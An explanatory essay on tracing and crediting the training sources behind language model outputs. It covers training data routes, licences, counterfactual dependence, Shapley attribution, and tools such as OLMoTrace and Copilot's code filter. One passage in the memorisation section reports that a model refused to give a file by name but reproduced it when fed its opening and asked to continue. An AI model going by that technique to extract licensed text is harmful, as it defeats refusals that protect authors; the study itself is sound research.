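# Can the Sources of a Language Model's Output Be Traced, and Is Credit Owed for Them?

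## How language models learn from code and text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code in response to requests. It learns to do this from its training data, a very large collection of documents such as web pages, academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and programs, most of which people wrote for other purposes. A model's output can closely resemble something in that collection, so authors have begun to ask whether a model took a result from them and whether anyone owes them credit as the source.

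The following example, used throughout, is invented. A programmer asks a model for a routine that reads dates in several formats ("3 March 2024", "2024-03-03", "03/03/24") and converts them to one standard form. The model writes thirty lines of Python that closely resemble a routine in a public repository, a folder of source code that its author has put online. Both versions make the same checks in the same order and apply the same odd rule to two-digit years. Other programmers have made forty forks of the repository, which are copies they can change. In some forks the variables have new names and the author's name is gone. The model's answer doesn't include any author's name, and the programmer has no direct way to learn its provenance, meaning which sources it came from and by what route.

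### Training and the weights

A model consists of a fixed procedure and a long list of numbers, the weights, which determine what the procedure produces. Training sets those numbers. Software first cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next and computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model had given to that token. If p was 2%, the loss is about 3.9. If p was 60%, it is about 0.5. For every weight, the program works out which direction of change would lower the loss, and it moves the weight a small step that way:

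new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this on batch after batch of documents, for trillions of tokens.

Leading commercial developers don't publish most details of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it for a family of open-data models, meaning models whose developer, here the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data as well as the weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in this opening phase, called pretraining. About 76% of the data came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. The GitHub pool held 137 billion tokens and the final mix drew 409 billion from it, so a routine in that pool was used in training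 about three times on average, not counting copies in forks.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, each showing a request and a good answer. For some of its coding examples, the Olmo team collected programming problems and had another model, QwQ-32B, write up to 16 answers to each. The team kept the answers that passed tests written by a third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Preference tuning usually follows, using pairs of a better and a worse answer.

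In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on its own attempts. This suits tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known results or programs that must pass tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, describes a generator that produces attempts while a trainer updates the weights to make successful ones more likely. When the Olmo team extended this stage from 750 steps to 2,300, the 32-billion-weight model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. The improvement came from longer training on the same problems, without new documents. Passing a test does not establish provenance, however. Tests for the date routine would check that "03/03/24" comes out correctly, and they would reward a routine the model recited as much as one it worked out.

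Developers vary the order of these stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed several open-data models from checkpoint to checkpoint. One had reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and another skipped fine-tuning.

After training, the model writes by sampling. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token at random according to them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. The Olmo team ran its tests with T = 0.6, which turns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% into roughly 73, 23 and 4%. Because the draw is random, the programmer who asks twice may get the familiar-looking routine once and a quite different one the next time.

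Training keeps no record of where anything came from. Each update adds together the corrections from a whole batch of documents and applies the total to all the weights. A finished weight is the sum of a very large number of such steps, and the parts of a sum can't be worked out from the total, since 12 may be 7 + 5 or 10 + 2. The weights are also too small to hold a copy of all the training text. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, while 5.5 trillion tokens of text take up about 22 terabytes, more than 300 times as much. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, also notes that a model's weights do not by default link back to its training data. Each document did shift the weights a little, so its effect is still in them, mixed with the effects of all the others.

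Asking a model for its source does not reliably reveal where its output came from, because the model generates its answer by the same token prediction. If the training data often mentioned a date routine together with its author, the answer may be right. Otherwise, the model may name a plausible but unrelated repository.

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage exactly or nearly so. Generalisation is its ability to give correct output for inputs that were not in the training data. A model does both, often within one answer. It can write out a common software licence word for word, because the text recurs in a vast number of files, and it can also handle a new combination of date formats. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and timing apparently matters too. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that memorisation is strongest near the end of training,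 so they searched the later training data for passages that matched their test questions and removed those passages. The 78.1% score on the AIME is therefore partly due to generalisation, though a filter that looks for matching strings of words will miss paraphrased questions.

### How a source can reach an output

A model can learn from a work most directly by training on it, as when a crawler copies a public repository and the routines in it become part of the training data. A collection cannot include work published after its cutoff date, which for Olmo 3 is the end of December 2024 for the main web collection and April 2023 for the collection of arXiv mathematics papers.

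Training on copies or discussions of the work is harder to trace. The Olmo team began its clean-up of web pages with 38.7 billion documents, 67% of which were exact copies. A further pass removed 23% of the remaining documents as near-duplicates, which are copies with small changes, such as different headers or footers. These passes can also remove credit. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-duplicates, so if ten blogs reprint the date routine, the version that survives may well be a late copy with the author's header missing. The team also cut stretches of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each. The standard text of a popular licence is longer than that, so a web page that carried it would probably have lost it. A forum thread that explains the trick with two-digit years can teach a model the trick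 without containing any of the original code.

A large part of the training data for language models is now text written by earlier models. About a tenth of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter phase after pretraining, consisted of Python files from GitHub that a model had rewritten, first for style and then for efficiency. If the date routine had been among them, Olmo 3 would have learned its logic from another model's wording. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced such links through the public documentation of four model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains up to eight steps long, some of them unknown to the developers. Licence conditions can pass down these chains unnoticed. The tracing tool reads only what developers disclose, so the true number of dependencies is probably higher.

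An author's work can also enter training data through users' conversations, a route the author may not think of. A programmer who pastes an unpublished routine into a chatbot to find a bug may be handing it over as training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on chats by default. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) lists the same default for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic adopted this default late. Before the change, which Wheeler (2025) records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model*, the company used chats for training only if the user had opted in.

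The terms for the tools that programmers use most appear in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a 2026 policy notice from GitHub about its coding assistant Copilot, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

| Product | Plans that feed training by default | What opting out changes | Outside the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Free, Plus, Pro | New conversations stay out of training; saved chats remain in the history | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces; the API |
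| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro, Pro+ (since 24 April 2026) | Prompts, suggestions and surrounding code stay out of training | Business and Enterprise |
| Claude and Claude Code | Free, Pro, Max | New and resumed chats stay out of training; Anthropic keeps them for 30 days instead of five years | Work, Government and Education plans; the API |

Keeping a repository private only partly protects its code from being used for training. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", but code that Copilot processes while the owner is working can be used for training unless the owner opts out. Opting out does not always cover everything. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may release the entire conversation for training even if the user has opted out, and Codex has a separate setting for the wider programming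 environment. Opting out also does not change the weights of existing models.

Before training on chats, developers try to detach them from the people who wrote them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how OpenAI, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, separated conversations from user accounts and filtered out some identifying details. This protects privacy, but it also removes the link to the writer that a later claim for credit would need. The problem surfaced in September 2026 in a dispute over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding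 Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), it said that the last two months of prompts from one of the mathematicians could not possibly have had any influence.

Lookup does not change the model's weights. A model with access to web search, or to the files on the programmer's machine, can open the repository and read the routine while composing its answer. The text, including the author's name, is available to the model for the length of the session, and the software can log which pages the model opened. Lookup is therefore the easiest route to trace, provided that someone keeps the log and shows it. The Canadian investigators found that GPT-4 gave sources only inconsistently, even when it had searched the web. Text that a model looks up may also be used for training, since a session in which Copilot reads someone else's routine in an open file may become training data.

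### Open-source licences

Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it, even after the code is posted on a public site. An open-source licence permits anyone to do those things on stated conditions. With a few exceptions, such as 0BSD and the Unlicense, these licences require anyone who passes the code on to keep the author's notice, which consists of a line naming the copyright holder and the text of the licence. The notice shows recipients that they have permission, and from whom, and it includes the disclaimer that shields the author from liability if the code fails. For many authors, the notice is also all they get in return for their work.

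Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, require little beyond the notice. A company may build the date routine into a closed commercial product as long as it includes the notice. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a program derived from the code to offer the whole program under the same licence and make its source code available.

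If the thirty lines in the example count as a copy, a permissive licence requires the programmer to include a few lines of text in the finished product, but a copyleft licence could require the programmer to publish the rest of the program as well. Whether they count as a copy is a legal question close to the one in the lawsuit over Copilot. The model delivered the routine without a licence notice, so the programmer does not know which kind of licence applies, or whether either does.

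## What it means for an output to come from a source

An author who complains that a model "took" a date routine from their repository may mean any of four things. Membership means the repository was in the model's training data. Similarity means the output resembles the author's code. Counterfactual dependence means a model trained without the repository would not have produced the routine, or would have produced it less often. Lookup means the system read the repository while answering. People in a dispute tend to establish one of these and then argue as if they had established another, most often treating similarity as proof of dependence.

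### How the four claims come apart

A work can be in the training data and have no detectable effect on a given answer. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, 2021) trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles, and compared the models that had seen a given article with those that had not. For most of the articles they held back for testing, no single training article made a noticeable difference to how well the models predicted the text. An author who finds their work in a published training set has therefore shown only that the model could have learned from it.

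An output can also resemble a work that was never in the training data. A model's date-handling routine may look like one in a repository published a year after the model's cutoff date, because date formats leave a programmer few choices. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested for such resemblance in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half, deleted every stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with them, and trained a new model. It still completed about 1% of the passages exactly, mostly predictable ones such as counting in Roman numerals.

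An output can depend on a work that was not in the training data and that it does not resemble. Suppose the author's Python code was not in the data, and the model learned the code's rule for two-digit years only from a forum thread. If the model later uses the rule in a spreadsheet formula that looks nothing like the code, the formula still depends on the author's idea, because it would not have appeared without the thread.

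Liu and colleagues created a more deliberate case of dependence on a text missing from the data. They took recent texts, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each by swapping in random tokens or flipping letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on the scrambled versions alone, several models could write out the original almost exactly, even though a search of that training data for the original wording would have found nothing. Whether a text is in the training data is therefore not always clear. In a talk on the same work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) asked whether a paraphrase or a Chinese translation of an article should count as the article.

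Lookup is a separate matter, since a model can open a page published yesterday, or open the repository and then write something else. The programmer can easily check whether the answer depended on the page by sending the same request several times with the page and several times without it. This requires no training.

### Measuring dependence

Counterfactual dependence has a definition precise enough to calculate with:

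dependence of output o on source S = P(o | model trained on D) − P(o | model trained on D without S), averaged over training runs

Here D is the whole training set, and o is a description of the output, such as "the answer contains the routine". The formula uses probabilities because the same model can give different answers to the same request. It averages because the same data can also produce different models, since training software usually starts from random weights and reads the documents in random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the effect of a source is a change in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In one of their small examples, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between training runs.

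Averaging over random seeds takes many training runs, even on a small scale. To measure the effect of 50 short passages on a small model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds and, for each seed, trained the model once with all the data and once without each passage, for a total of 2,550 runs.

The formula derives from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which concerned programs that sort items, such as photographs, into labelled classes. Feldman took the probability that a program gives an item its recorded label after training on the full dataset, and subtracted the probability when that item is left out. A large difference, above 0.5 for example, means that the program memorised the label, because the rest of the data was not enough to predict it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang used the same subtraction to measure the effect of one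 item on another. Leaving out 50,000 images one at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained a few thousand models on random 70% subsets and compared the models trained with a given image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found 1,298 test images that depended strongly on exactly one training image.

Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to language models, measuring accuracy at predicting the next token instead of a correct label, and called it counterfactual memorisation. The pairs of articles that most strongly influenced each other were almost identical, such as the same news agency report on two websites. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates their definition unchanged.

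Philosophers had much the same idea earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's account, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. The formula defines a quantity, and how to estimate that quantity is a separate question. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls this distinction a major lesson of recent work. Retraining measures the quantity directly, and influence functions approximate it without retraining.

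The following numbers for the date routine are invented.

| Training data | Answers that contain the routine | Dependence on what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | – |
| Without the author's repository | 58% | 2 points |
| Without the repository and its forks | 57% | 3 points |
| Without any program that uses the method | 5% | 55 points |

The model's accuracy depends almost entirely on the method and very little on the author's repository. A developer could truthfully report either the 2-point drop or the 55-point drop, depending on what counted as the source. The 2-point drop is hard to measure, because telling 60% from 58% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 5,000 answers from each model, before allowing for differences between training runs. The 55-point figure may be too high, because removing thousands of programs may make the model worse at handling dates in general,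 and the formula would count that loss as dependence on the method.

The description of the output matters as much as the choice of source. Suppose the author's code contains a misspelt comment. When the model is trained on the full data, 3% of its answers repeat the misspelling, and when it is trained without the repository and its forks, none do. The difference is only 3 percentage points, but every answer with the misspelling depends on that code. Someone who wants to know whether the model copied this author should measure how often the misspelling appears.

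### When several sources would each have been enough

The repository's figure is only 2 points because the forks and other programs teach the same thing. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. In their stock example, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. The victim would have died without any one of them, so removing one assassin at a time doesn't identify a killer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that experiments on neural networks systematically miss redundant causes for this reason.

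Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in the roughly 38,000 articles in their data that had near-duplicates. The more copies an article had, the lower its counterfactual memorisation tended to be (a correlation of −0.39). Training each model on a random quarter of the data reduces the problem when there are few copies, because a single fork is missing from three quarters of the models. With forty forks, the chance that a given model has seen none of them is about one in 100,000, and the repository's own effect disappears. As more people copy a routine, a model becomes more likely to recite it, but the recitation depends less on the author's own copy.

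Preemption, a related case, arises when developers remove duplicates. In Lewis's example, one assassin shoots, and a second, who was ready to fire, sees this and holds back. The first assassin caused the death, although the victim would have died anyway. Suppose the clean-up software keeps the author's page and discards nine reprints. The model learned the routine only from the author's page, but if that page had been missing, the software would have kept a reprint. A retraining test would therefore show little or no dependence on the page if it was removed before the clean-up, but could show a great deal if it was removed afterwards. For the test to be fair, researchers have to state when they removed the page.

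Testing groups of documents avoids some of these failures. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) points out that removing one example among billions is unlikely to change a model measurably, so a useful test must remove many at once. But testing groups does not identify a single origin. *LMD3* (2024) drops the hypothesis that a model's behaviour traces back to a small set of examples. That hypothesis is false in the date example, because the 55 points belong to a very large number of programs.

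### Dividing the effect among sources

The Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work, is one way to divide the 55 points among the sources. Each source's share is the amount it raises the probability when it is added to the training data, averaged over every possible order of adding the sources one at a time. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied this method to training data.

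For the date routine there are three groups of sources: the repository, its forks, and all other programs that use the method. The calculation needs a model for each combination of groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the routine appears in 40% of answers with only the repository in the data, 45% with only the forks, 57% with only the other programs, 50% with the repository and forks, and 59% with the repository and other programs. The repository joins first in two of the six orders and adds 35 points each time. It adds 5 points when it joins second after the forks, and 2 points in each of the other three orders. The average is 81/6, or 13.5 points.

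| Source | Points lost when only this group is missing | Shapley value | Shapley value with forks always added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's repository | 2 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| Forks | 1 | 15.5 | 1 |
| Other programs | 10 | 26 | 35.5 |
| Total | 13 | 55 | 55 |

Removing one group at a time accounts for only 13 of the 55 points, because the remaining groups make up for much of the loss. Shapley values always add up to the total. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of four fairness conditions, and only the Shapley value meets all four. The other three are that sources with equal effects get equal shares, that a source that never changes the score gets nothing, and that when scores are added together, each source's share of the sum equals the sum of its shares of each score.

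It is still unfair to authors, since the forks in the table earn more than the repository they copied. Zheng and colleagues prove that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the copies take exactly half of the total value, so a middleman could claim half the payment by copying files. Their remedy, shown in the last column, counts only the orders in which originals join before copies. This requires knowing which version is the original, and that may be impossible if the collection has lost its author names and dates.

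Computing Shapley shares is impractical with many sources because each additional source doubles the number of combinations. Treating forty forks separately would require more than a trillion training sets. Shapley shares also suit payment better than credit, because money has to be divided. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying copyright owners in proportion to their shares. Naming a second author takes nothing away from the first, so a small share is a poor reason to leave a name out.

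### Whether reasoning and copying exclude each other

Disputes over a model's proof or program are often about whether the model reasoned or copied. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) proposes treating an output as evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and as evidence of reasoning if no one can, with an exemption for common knowledge. This test works for a long passage of distinctive prose but gives odd results in harder cases.

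Suppose a model proves a new theorem by joining a lemma from one paper to a lemma from another. This is recombination, which means building a new result from techniques that each appear in earlier work. Nobody can find a near-duplicate of the proof, so it counts as reasoning. Yet if the model finds the proof in 30% of attempts, and in 1% when either paper is missing (invented numbers), the output depends heavily on both papers. Removing one source at a time now gives too much credit instead of too little. It assigns each paper the full 29-point difference, so the total is twice the difference, while the Shapley value assigns each 14.5 points. A mathematician who combined the lemmas this way would claim the theorem and cite both lemmas without contradiction.

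When the output is a standard method that any expert would reach, like most of the date routine, it looks copied because near-duplicates are everywhere, but it hardly depends on any one of them. Resemblance is informative only where the writer had a real choice. A program has to find out which format a date is in before converting it, so if two routines both start with that check, this is weak evidence that one was copied from the other. A shared and arbitrary rule for two-digit years is better evidence, unless hundreds of other programs also use it.

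A model may also rediscover a proof it never saw, such as one published in a 1987 journal that no crawler copied. A reader who finds the old paper will suspect copying because the two proofs are nearly identical, and cannot tell from the proof alone whether the model copied it. The paper was not in the training data, so there is nothing to remove. To show that the model found the proof independently, the developer would still have to rule out indirect sources, such as a review article or lecture notes. The 1987 author has priority in either case.

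These cases are confusing because "reasoning" describes what the model does while it produces an answer, whereas "derived from a source" describes how it became able to produce one. Changing the problem can test for reasoning. If the programmer asks for the routine with a different rule for two-digit years and an unfamiliar date format, and the new code works, the model is doing more than replaying a stored passage. That result does not change the 55 points. An answer can be both constructed and derived, as when a student works out a long division by a method that a teacher taught. So a developer who shows that the model worked through a proof step by step has not answered the person whose lemma the proof depends on.

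The formula concerns an output's dependence on a particular source, which varies greatly. A recited poem depends on one text and its copies, while a competent date routine depends on a method spread over thousands of files. "Derived" is therefore not an empty word, as one might object, even though every output depends on the training data as a whole.

A sceptic may object that the model only appears to construct its output and is really stitching memorised fragments together. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. Every passage that they traced after deletion and retraining had a near-duplicate still in the data, and they found no sign of creative generalisation. But they had selected passages that a model already completed word for word, and their largest model had 2.8 billion weights, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal creative generalisation. The objection also depends on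 the size of the fragments. Stitching whole paragraphs together is copying, but correctly combining lemmas and proof techniques is a large part of what mathematicians do.

Recall and construction do exclude each other in the extreme case where a model recites a long, distinctive text word for word, because the stored passage then explains the whole output.

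## Searching for a source in the training data

Membership, the claim that a work was in the training data, is the easiest of an author's four possible claims to check when the developer publishes that data, because anyone can search it. The leading commercial developers keep theirs private. An author who suspects that one of their models was trained on a particular work has to search public code instead or infer from the model's behaviour what the training data contained.

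### Tracing an answer through an open corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool on the Allen Institute for AI's public chat page for its OLMo models. The tool compares an answer with the model's entire training data, which for the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of the training data for every answer would take far too long, so the team built an index called a suffix array in advance. It lists every position in the data in dictionary order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the list, then repeats the check on the half where it belongs. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

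The tool first finds the longest spans of the answer that occur word for word in the data. For each token, it searches the sorted list for the rest of the answer from that token on. That text almost never occurs in full, but the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. Similarly, a search for "Johnstone" in a directory without that name ends between "Johnston" and "Jones", and no entry matches more of its first letters than "Johnston". The tool therefore needs only one search per token. It drops spans that lie inside longer ones, and it doesn't let a span start or stop in the middle of a word or continue past a full stop or line break.

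Most of these spans are common phrases, so the tool then keeps only the unusual ones. For each span, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, and it keeps the spans with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. A span of three tokens that each make up one in 100,000 of the data has a product of 10⁻¹⁵, so it counts as more unusual than a span of five tokens that each make up one in 100, which has a product of 10⁻¹⁰. The team also tried keeping the longest spans, but this turned up less relevant documents.

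For each remaining span, the tool fetches up to ten documents that contain it, picking ten at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with the request and the answer, giving more weight to rare words. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.5 seconds on average. A human expert graded the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.9 and the top five an average of 1.4. The ranking can help readers find relevant documents, but many of the documents it lists are only loosely connected to the answer.

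The design suits prose better than code. Because a span stops at every line break, the tool would split a match with the thirty-line date routine into separate lines and keep only the rarest ones. If the author's repository and its forty forks all contain one of those lines, the tool shows ten of the 41 files, and the author's own file has about a one-in-four chance of being among them.

A match is also limited as evidence. In one test, an OLMo model correctly answered a problem from the 2024 AIME, and its answer contained the step 10!/(4!(10−4)!) = 210, which appears verbatim in the fine-tuning data. That step counts the ways to choose four things from ten, a calculation used in many problems. The match shows that the model had been trained on this calculation, but not that it had been trained on the problem. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn readers not to treat the matching documents as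 causes of an answer, or even as support for it.

Readers can easily mistake a match in the training data for the source of an output. When the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, its researchers searched for the sum 36 + 59, which Anthropic had studied by tracing the internal processes of its own model. They found the sum and its answer several times in their training data, and GeekWire concluded that a model might simply have repeated an answer it had seen. But the search covered OLMo's training data, not that of Anthropic's model, and even for OLMo it showed only that the sum was in the data, not that OLMo's answer came from it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at the institute, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she found the explanation intuitive.

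### Comparing code with public repositories

GitHub Copilot runs a narrower search. According to GitHub, it compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on the site. That is perhaps four lines of Python. GitHub's *Preview* explains that the first version of this filter ignored differences in spacing. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot either discards a matching suggestion or shows it with links to the matching files and any licences it found for them.

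This check misses a lot. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can lack recent work and deleted repositories. In the editor, Copilot shows references only for suggestions the programmer accepts, and it doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered. A two-line trick for two-digit years would be too short to count as a match.

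The index also covers public code as of its last refresh, which differs from Copilot's training data. A match therefore shows that the same text exists on GitHub, but not whether the model learned it there. GitHub's *Find matching code* includes a sample log in which the suggestion is FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise where a program counts upwards and replaces some of the numbers with words. One of the matching files carries the GNU General Public License. A programmer who treated that file as the source might put a copyleft licence on an exercise that many people have written independently.

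Length is a poor guide to whether a match is distinctive. In an early study of Copilot, GitHub (2021) counted only overlaps of at least 60 "words", or about six average lines of code. Its example of a 100-"word" suggestion was a search pattern that repeated the same few symbols.

Renaming is a bigger problem, because a model usually adapts names to the programmer's own file. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and had several tools look for the originals. They scored each tool by the average of 1/rank, so always ranking the right file first would score 100% and always ranking it second would score 50%. With 60-token fragments, their own tool scored 90%, while OLMoTrace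 scored 44% because each new name split a matching span into short pieces that many files share.

Gurioli and colleagues' tool uses winnowing, an older method from plagiarism detection. The software strips out spacing and comments and converts every run of five characters into a number. It then keeps the smallest number from each group of four neighbours, and these form the file's fingerprint. Two files that share many of these numbers probably share code, even if some of the names differ, since a new name changes only the numbers around it. Checking fingerprints against billions of files is slow, so a small neural network first picks 100 likely candidates. The tool can still find only what is in the collection it searches. When a closed model's training data is unavailable, tools have to search the web instead, with mixed results. In tests on 100 programming tasks, *CodeGenLink* (2025) returned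 263 links, of which human judges rated 14 highly relevant to the generated code.

### How often models reproduce existing text

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a tutorial on changing a tyre, to 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since they couldn't see the training data, they searched ten terabytes of web text gathered up to March 2022. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the characters in the output belonged to passages of at least 50 characters that appeared exactly in that text. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

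Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and many runs of that length are stock phrases. The researchers therefore ran the same count on texts that people had written for similar tasks and found far less overlap, apart from some outright plagiarism. When the models were asked for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events they could have read about in training as for later ones, which suggests that memorisation accounts for a good part of it. Long copies were rare, with about 2.5% of the answers containing a run of 100 characters from the web and about 0.01% containing a run of 1,000.

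GitHub says that under 1% of Copilot's code suggestions match public code, but doesn't explain how it counted. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, found higher rates in a harder test. They chose 7,347 Java methods (a method is a named block of code that does one job) from popular copyleft projects that existed before GPT-4's training ended, and gave the model each method's first line and description. JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code, flagged answers for 239 of the 6,917 methods with usable results, or 3.5%. When the prompt also included the rest of the file's code, the number rose to 675, or nearly 10%, so a programmer who has already accepted some copyleft code may be more likely to receive more of it. The method names and descriptions came from the projects, so these rates may not apply to programmers who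 describe a task in their own words.

Adafruit, an American electronics company that publishes example code for hobbyists, tested in 2026 whether language models reproduce its files. *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates* reports that Phillip Torrone, the company's managing director, ran 332 probes on models with downloadable weights. One of them, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, reproduced word for word 53% of a short script for a small display. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused about 60% of the time when Torrone asked for a file by name, but it complied every time when he gave it the first 40% of the same file and asked it to continue. Torrone found that memorisation rates were 10 to 100 times as high for code as for textbook prose.

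Those probes measure what someone can deliberately extract from a model when thousands of beginners have copied the files. They don't measure how often a programmer would receive such a script unasked. A refusal is no evidence that a model lacks the text, since rewording the request was enough to get it.

Copyleft code can also enter training data unintentionally. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined six public code collections used to train 53 language models. Of their 514 million files, 38 million (7%) were exact duplicates of files from projects with strong copyleft licences, and every collection contained at least 5%. Dataset builders usually select code by the licence of the whole repository, so they can include copyleft files that someone has copied into a permissively licensed project. The true share is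 probably higher, because an exact comparison misses a file with even one changed character. Popescu didn't examine the models' output, so the 7% figure doesn't show how likely an answer is to contain copyleft code.

### Borrowed logic in new words

Suppose the author's date routine converts two-digit years to four digits with a simple test: if the year is below 43, add 2000, otherwise add 1900. The model writes 1943 + ((year − 43) mod 100), where "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100. Both give the same result for every two-digit year, such as 2024 for "24" and 1943 for "43". They share almost no text apart from the number 43, so neither Copilot's filter nor a fingerprint would connect them.

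Researchers who study copied code call such a pair a Type 4 clone. Types 1 to 3 are exact copies, copies with new names, and copies with some edited statements. Text comparison detects those three with varying success, but it can miss Type 4 clones because it compares how symbols are arranged, and two programs can compute the same thing with quite different arrangements. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* that a low similarity score is no evidence of how new code came about.

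Finding this kind of copying requires running the programs. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used two versions of the same model, one from before a late stage of training on code and one from after it. They picked functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, from the code used in that stage, and gave both versions the first line of each function and the code that came before it. An AI coding agent then wrote ten test inputs per function, ran the original and the models' versions, and compared the results. The researchers counted a function as memorised if the later model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the earlier model's did not, and the later model's code was worded clearly differently from the original.

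Between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met this standard for the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights, depending on the programming language and dataset. For two older models, the figure was 0.3% to 0.5%. In one case, the model rebuilt a function that contained fixed values for particular cities. Its version had a completely different form but gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version of the model produced unrelated rules. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the agent caught. The extra training may also have made the later model a better programmer in general, which would account for some of the cases but would not explain how it reproduced arbitrary values for cities.

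This test needs the original function, so it can check a suspected source but cannot search a corpus for an unknown one. It also does not always identify a single author. The functions that the model reproduced in new wording had on average 83 other functions in the data with similar meaning, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Gurioli and colleagues limited their tool to exact and renamed copies because rewritten code may be a transformation of one source or a blend of many.

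### Inferring membership from a closed model

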